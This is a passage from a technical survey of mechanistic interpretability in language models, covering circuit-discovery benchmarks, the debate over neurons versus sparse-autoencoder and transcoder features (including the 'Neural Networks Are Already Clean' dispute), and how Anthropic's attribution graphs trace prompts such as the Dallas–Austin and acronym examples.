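| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
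| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Science (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Science (easy), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | 0.80 | 1.04 | – |
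| Science (hard), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | – |

EAP-IG is the safest default. Its average CPR over the 11 rows is 1.56, compared with 0.93 for EAP. On CMD the averages are almost the same, at 0.07 and 0.08, and plain EAP did slightly better on two of the harder tasks for Llama. Selecting stable edges improved CPR in seven of nine cases, usually slightly, but made CMD much worse on multiple choice in Llama.

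An ensemble that averages three kinds of EAP score with a learned mask got the highest CPR scores on the two smallest models. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. The team submitted no results for Gemma or Llama, so the ensemble's lead applies only to models with up to half a billion parameters.

On indirect objects in Gemma, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits prefer the correct name about three times as strongly as the model does. The CMD of 0.04 in the same row must come from different circuits. Researchers select edges with large positive scores to get a high CPR, but large scores of either sign to get a low CMD. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

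Exact patching of each edge did not always score best. On indirect objects, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they had to use fewer prompts, and testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check the edges directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random scores got 0.44, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71. The slower version of EAP-IG got the highest score, 0.81, and exact patching got only 0.28. One artificial model is weak evidence, but these scores give no reason to think that EAP-IG identifies the right edges more often than plain EAP.

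In 2026, Arora and colleagues put RelP's modified gradients into the benchmark's two best attribution methods. RelP's lead on that benchmark makes it a strong candidate for scoring edges, including in Llama 3.1 8B. Since RelP changes the scores and the stable-edge method changes how researchers select edges from them, combining the two would be a natural next test.

All these methods return a list of nodes and edges without a description of what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that working this out still largely requires human analysis, and proposes a benchmark for language-model agents that attempt it.

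## Choosing between neurons and learned features as nodes

A circuit search can find the right nodes and still explain little until someone works out what each node represents. Neurons are the obvious nodes to try first because they are already part of the network, so researchers don't have to train anything to read them. Around 2023, however, much of the field switched to learned features on the grounds that a single neuron often represents several things. In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

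### The cat-and-car neuron and superposition

The best-known evidence against using neurons as nodes is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. On the usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons*, cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron responds to both by chance. If so, a researcher who sees this neuron in a circuit can't tell from its activation whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

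Superposition would explain why such neurons exist. Text and images contain far more things worth detecting than a layer has neurons, but most of them are absent from any one input. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. When the features were common, the networks kept only the most important ones. When the features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

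For example, the activations of two neurons can serve as coordinates on a plane, where each of five concepts has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. Taking the dot product of the activations with a concept's direction checks for that concept. If only "dog" is present, with a strength of 1, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each result and applying a ReLU leaves only "dog" above zero.

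The check fails when certain pairs of concepts occur together. If "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and a text contains both "dog" and "heart", their dot products fall to 0.19 and the one for "apple" rises to 0.62. The network then detects an apple and misses the other two. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses the same three words to illustrate this risk. But if each concept appears independently in one text in 100, two or more of the five appear together in only about one text in 1,000, so the network can represent three extra concepts and rarely make this mistake.

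*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. A network with superposition must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, in a layer with two neurons, two concepts could lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

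Neurons can be poor nodes even without superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and people found the components easier to interpret. According to *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), neurons also had practical problems, because lists of them came without a stated threshold and one study's findings did not carry over to the next.

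### Sparse autoencoders

If the network stores concepts along directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by computing a long list of feature activations, f, from an activation vector, x, and then rebuilding x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The autoencoder learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b and c. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

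‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to activate only a few features at a time. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_dec, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long columns.

The penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose b is zero, λ is 1, and x has a length of 5 and lies along one feature's direction. An activation f of 5 would rebuild x perfectly, but the loss, (5 − f)² + f, is lowest when f is 4.5. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

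*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2023, made the method popular. They split the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. An evaluator who didn't know which units were which rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons.

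This is good evidence that interpretable directions exist in that model. It doesn't show that the layer contains 4,000 concepts, since the researchers choose the number of features before training.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder trained on an MLP block's output describes what the block produced, but not how the block computed it. To trace the circuit further back, researchers still have to go through the neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to do the block's job. It takes the block's input, x, and predicts the block's output through a list of feature activations, z:

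z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − m̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

Apart from small details, a transcoder differs from an autoencoder only in that it is trained to reproduce the MLP block's output for a given input instead of the input itself.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used this for circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Suppose a feature in an early layer has activation z and output direction v, and a feature in a later layer has input weights w. At the same token position, with the normalisation held fixed, the early feature directly adds

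z × (v · w)

to the later feature's weighted sum. The product v · w depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt. If it is 0.5, the early feature contributes 1 when its activation is 2 and nothing when it is inactive. A researcher can therefore separate what the connection always does from how active it was on one prompt.

Contributions between neurons can be split similarly, since the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues are also dot products of output and input weights. Using transcoders instead should leave far fewer active units, and so fewer contributions to read. But a transcoder replaces part of the original network and may compute the same output in a different way. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, carry the same risk.

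### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues built some of the first circuits from learned features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which appeared in 2024. They used sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and wrote every activation vector as

x = x̂ + error

An autoencoder's error is the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. Some researchers treated this error as a node alongside the learned features, so that their graph computed exactly what the model computes. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each feature, kept the features whose estimated effect was above a threshold, and scored the edges between them in a similar way.

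In "Sparse Feature Circuits", feature circuits for subject-verb agreement were much smaller than neuron circuits that recovered the same share of the behaviour. The paper also uses readable features to edit a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person read the features in its circuit and ablated those that had nothing to do with the profession, which made the classifier rely much less on gender. An edit like this would be riskier with polysemantic neurons, because ablating one could also remove something the classifier needs.

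### Problems with learned features

Keeping the reconstruction error as a node makes the features and the error add up exactly to the original activations, but nobody can say what the error represents. If it has a large effect, part of the circuit remains unexplained.

The features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting). In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". Training penalizes each active feature, so it favors a solution in which the "short" feature also carries the first-letter information and the general feature stays off. A researcher who labels the general feature "starts with s" will then find that it doesn't fire on some words that start with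 "s", for no apparent reason.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) note in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* that sparse autoencoders often perform poorly in causal evaluations, which test whether changing a feature has the expected effect. Arora and colleagues add that methods trained on labelled examples often do better in applications such as steering.

Autoencoders get similar scores on common aggregate metrics whether the transformer they are applied to has been trained or has random weights. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned. Text may already have many sparse, overlapping features that a random network largely preserves, or the random network may create some of this structure itself. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but researchers need a comparison with random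 networks to find out how many.

Using learned features also requires training a second model, such as an autoencoder. *Calibrated concept profiles* lists what researchers lose when they stop using neurons directly, without claiming that either unit is better. A neuron is part of the model, so researchers can remove it to test what it does and repeat the same measurement at another point in training. An autoencoder may need retraining at each point, and the new features may not match the old ones.

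### How small a circuit of neurons can be

Arora and colleagues question whether feature circuits were ever smaller than neuron circuits. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as neurons, and they argue that the comparisons should have used the block's hidden units instead. Unlike the output entries, each hidden unit has its own nonlinearity, which makes it more likely to represent something meaningful.

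They tested both on the same subject-verb benchmark as Marks and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has four sentence types, ranging from "The parents" to sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each type, they chose nodes using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on another 40, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is ablated, which should be close to 0.

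Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. With integrated gradients, the hidden-unit circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Using RelP, the relevance method, removed this difference, and about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Circuits built from neurons were also smaller than those built from the alternatives when the researchers had no matched pairs of sentences and chose nodes from the original sentences alone, with zero as the baseline. Tests on two sizes of Gemma 2 supported the same conclusion. The edges were less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers had to keep about a tenth of the candidate edges to get a faithfulness above 80%, which is far too many to read.

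Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also traced 50 questions that need two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to find groups of features for Dallas, Texas and Austin in another model. In Llama, the circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

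The match with the earlier work is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and left out more than 90% of the neurons. In the interventions, multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

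Arora and colleagues also changed one "say a capital" neuron on its own across all 50 questions. In most of them, the model then answered with the state, such as "Texas", instead of its capital. A single neuron can therefore have a large and consistent effect on a reasoning step. But 257 nodes for one short question are still too many for a person to interpret comfortably, which Arora and colleagues name as a limitation.

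Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, so it has been peer-reviewed, unlike most recent work on neurons. It makes a good case for using hidden units as the baseline whenever someone proposes a new kind of learned feature. It offers less evidence on whether most neurons have a clear meaning, since a neuron can matter in a circuit and still respond to many other things.

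### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, makes that larger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and benefits if people believe that models are easy to understand. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, in a funding round partly meant to develop its core product. Goodfire doesn't obviously benefit if people prefer neurons to learned features, because its earlier demo, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* and retired in February, used learned features.

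Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that the images that activate it share a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

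These extra images matter because people can find a pattern in almost anything, as the annotators in the BERT study did with random directions. If the V shape correctly predicts which new images activate the neuron, it describes more than just the old images. But it may not be the whole explanation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

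Cammarata also withdraws the example that gave superposition its name, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car detector over a layer of dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature spread over earlier ones.

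His third piece of evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons should instead start combining unrelated things in the same neuron.

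### Recursive generalization and the 90% estimate

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, and as training continues it also comes to detect related patterns, then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, though someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic.

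Other neurons only seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the case of a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded strings from web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to contain more "pr" words.

His main figure for language models comes from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the model's poles do a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots. Another 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

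The audit used an automated tool to judge the contexts in which a neuron fires, and researchers then examined some of the apparent exceptions more closely. The tool made mistakes. It considered only the text before the token on which the neuron fired, so it reported unrelated functions for a neuron about the Titanic that often fired just before the word "boat".

Cammarata did not use one fixed definition of a job. A neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages could count as having one job or two. The result also depends on whether weak activations are included. The Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata somewhat opposes applying one threshold to every neuron, and asks readers to treat the percentage as a broad indication.

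Neurons in Qwen3, like those in Llama 3, apply the function SiLU to one number and multiply the result by a second number, so the activation is positive whenever the two numbers have the same sign. For example, 3 and 2 give an activation of about 5.7, while −1 and −8 give about 2.2. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for examining such neurons, distinguishes all four sign combinations because they sometimes have quite different functions. Counting a neuron's jobs per pole, meaning per sign of its activation, groups these combinations in pairs.

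### The objection that the criterion is too loose

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The two sides may be using different tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning:

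- it fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it has one causal role in the model
- nobody can split it into smaller parts.

The same unit can pass one test and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron has an understandable history, but its inputs hardly seem coherent to someone who doesn't know that history. Whether it has one causal role depends on what later neurons do with its output.

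If the neuron appears in a circuit, a researcher still has to check whether a piece of spelling or a phrase about home repairs activated it. Cammarata's claim would be useful if it is right, because related meanings are easier to list than arbitrary ones, but the neuron's activation would remain ambiguous.

Nanda also doubts that interpreting neurons one at a time can give a complete picture. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons' labels would be correct but wouldn't reveal this role. So even if each neuron looks sensible on its own, several together could store further meanings.

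### The companion paper's tests

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which it published on its own website on 10 November. Cammarata is a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks consist of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

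Researchers tested how many neurons a mixture-of-experts model needs at once by ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its experts on each forward pass. This raised the model's average cross-entropy loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This modest effect suggests that describing only the strongest activations captures most of what the neurons do.

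Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different roles each neuron has. For each text that activates a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and they grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is stricter than comparing the texts themselves, because it checks what the network does with the neuron. It also changes the question, since a neuron that responds to two unrelated things can still count as having one mode if the network uses both in the same way. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

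The last set of tests used descriptions written by AI agents that could run experiments on each neuron:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A simulator predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
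- The agents wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% figure is the most impressive of these because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron's activity in the running model. The 95% figure is easier to achieve because the comparison is only with random text. The record activations show that the agents found a strong trigger, but not that they found all the others. Testingthewaters, who asks in a post which texts Goodfire used, suggests also testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

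### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Some of the excitement about the essay came from comparing its 90% figure with one from 2023, when the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. As thezvi notes, the two figures are not directly comparable.

The older figure counts neurons for which a description could account for more than half of the variation in activation. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the total as 5,203 out of about 307,000. The newer figure counts poles that seem to have one main job. For example, the Trump neuron's weak activations on MAGA hats would lower the score of a description that mentioned only Trump, but Cammarata would count them as part of the same job. The two figures also come from different models and tools. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in 2023 from lists of examples,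 while current agents can run experiments.

A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current tools, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the increase isn't due to chance. Since the network hasn't changed since 2019, the increase must come from better tools or a looser criterion. Measuring how much comes from each would require scoring the same neurons under both criteria.

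### The replication on 23 models

The sparsity result in the companion paper came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 28 November and has not been peer reviewed. For each model, the test measures how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

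In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smaller model to 21.5% in the larger one. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The number also rose in the other three families, though by much less in some.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons per token, smallest model | Neurons per token, largest model | Increase |
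|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 | 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 | 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 | 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 | 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons, far fewer than these totals, because their circuit only had to reproduce the choice between two forms of a verb and because they fixed the other neurons at their averages instead of zero. The circuits in the replication had to include nearly everything the model uses to predict ordinary text. A researcher may have to read only a few hundred neurons to explain one behaviour, but would have to read hundreds of thousands to explain all of a large model's activity on one token.

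The post also questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose, or 7.8%. They also kept every neuron in a shared expert that is always on, which brings the total to about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of the neurons together, they found that the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

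Part of the apparent clarity of expert neurons may come from the router. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised even if they would respond to many other kinds of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the router may not explain the clarity there. None of these tests measures what the neurons mean, so inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

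## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Researchers find most of the circuits described so far by averaging over many prompts for one task, such as choosing a verb form. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. It shows which learned features were active, how much each one contributed to later features, and how these contributions led to the next token. The best-known method comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

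### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder imitates all of a model's MLP blocks together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP block at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

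ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A feature has one set of input weights but a separate output vector for each layer it writes to. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks, so a feature in the first block has 17 output vectors.

Training minimises

(sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²) + λ × (sum over features of tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a))

Here y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, a is a feature's activation, and d is all of that feature's output vectors concatenated. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Making a strongly active feature more active therefore barely increases the penalty, so the penalty acts roughly like a count of active features.

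The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because each feature can write to many layers. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, possibly because the residual stream grows through the network and would otherwise drown out what earlier layers wrote. Ordinary transcoders need a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer.

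With the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another across several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter path from the cross-layer version is a simpler but less accurate account.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

Once trained, the transcoder can replace the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. It keeps the original attention heads but computes every MLP output from features.

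With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which has many tokens that are easy to predict. Still, the replacement often predicts a different token, partly because errors in each layer affect the next and accumulate.

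To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and make two changes to the replacement:

1. At every layer and position, they add the error y − ŷ as a constant. This corrects each MLP output exactly.
2. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the values from the original run.

The local model then produces exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match after the correction, with the error terms containing the whole of each MLP output. The important measure is how much of the computation goes through features rather than error terms.

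The second change makes the interactions between features linear. With its attention weights fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results. The features have replaced the MLP nonlinearities, so every step from one feature's output to the next feature's input only multiplies by constants and adds.

### Edges that add up

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the input tokens, the features active at each position, the errors, and the logits of likely next tokens.

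The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between them. This virtual weight covers every route from the source's output vectors to the target's input weights, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A backward pass from the target gives the weights for all its sources at once, provided the program stops the gradient at every nonlinearity.

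Suppose a target feature has three incoming edges. One source has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. Another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1, so it contributes −1. An error node contributes 0.5. The target's pre-activation, meaning its value before JumpReLU, is

3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5

If the target's threshold is 1, its activation is 2.5. Without the source that contributes 3, the sum would be −0.5 and the target's activation would be 0.

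These edges are exact for the local replacement model as long as attention is frozen, whereas attribution patching scores estimate the effect of a change. They describe how the replacement model computes the output, which may differ from how the original model does.

### Indirect influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes that most affect the output. A node's direct edge to the logit doesn't measure the effect the node can have through long chains of other features.

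To measure indirect influence, the program takes the absolute value of every edge and divides by the total going into each target. In the example, the absolute values are 3, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 4.5, so the three sources get shares of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the target has a share of 0.3 in a logit, the first source influences that logit by 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.2 through this target. The program multiplies the shares along every other path in the same way and adds the results. If A is the matrix of shares, the total influence of each node on every other is

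B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers paths with one edge, A² paths with two edges, and so on.

The program then ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. Among the edges that remain, it keeps those that account for 98% of the influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%.

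The next table shows the trade-off on one prompt, in which the model had to complete the acronym of an invented organisation. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features still in the graph, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Both errors and pruned nodes lower it.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
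| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the score uses absolute values, a path that raises a logit by 5 and another that lowers it by 5 both count as influential, even though their effects cancel. The score is useful for choosing which nodes to read, but the reader still has to check the signs.

### Reading the "DAG" graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. "DAG" is a single token here, so the model has to find all three letters before it writes anything.

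Read from the prompt to the output, the graph has these steps:

1. Features at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" respond to those words.
2. Attention heads carry their output to the last position. There it activates features that promote a letter in a particular place, such as "say D_" for a D in first place and "say _A" for an A in second place.
3. "Digital" and "Analytics" both contribute to "say DA_" features. Together with the features for the G, these activate "say DAG" features.
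4. The "say DAG" features raise the logit of "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also raise it.

The word features also have direct edges to the logit, which pass only through attention heads. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't record.

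Each name in this list stands for a group of features, which the researchers call a supernode. They form these groups by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

To check the graph, the researchers multiplied the activations of each group of features by −1 in the original model. Inhibiting the features for a word also inhibited the features for its initial, and inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Inhibiting "say _A", which has only one feature, had little effect on the logit until they multiplied its activation by −5. For each intervention, they chose the layers where it had the largest effect on the output, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the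 edges than for their size.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It starts with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

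In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "say Austin", a shortcut that runs alongside the two-step reasoning.

When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals.

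In the most convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the middle step, the state. They inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut from Dallas had determined the answer, changing the state should have made little difference. Some swaps needed stronger interventions, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

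The intervention's effects on the model's answer are better evidence for the graph than its effects on other features. The intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and within that range, its direct effects on features agree with the graph by construction.

### Two routes through an addition problem

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "36+59=" has two main routes. One estimates the sum at about 92, using features such as "add something near 57". The other computes only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95.

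Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a "lookup table" feature between the inputs and the sum. A feature's pre-activation is a sum with one part from each number, so it must satisfy

h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4)

If the feature is positive for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be positive for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which sums to 5. So no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and there must be an intermediate step.

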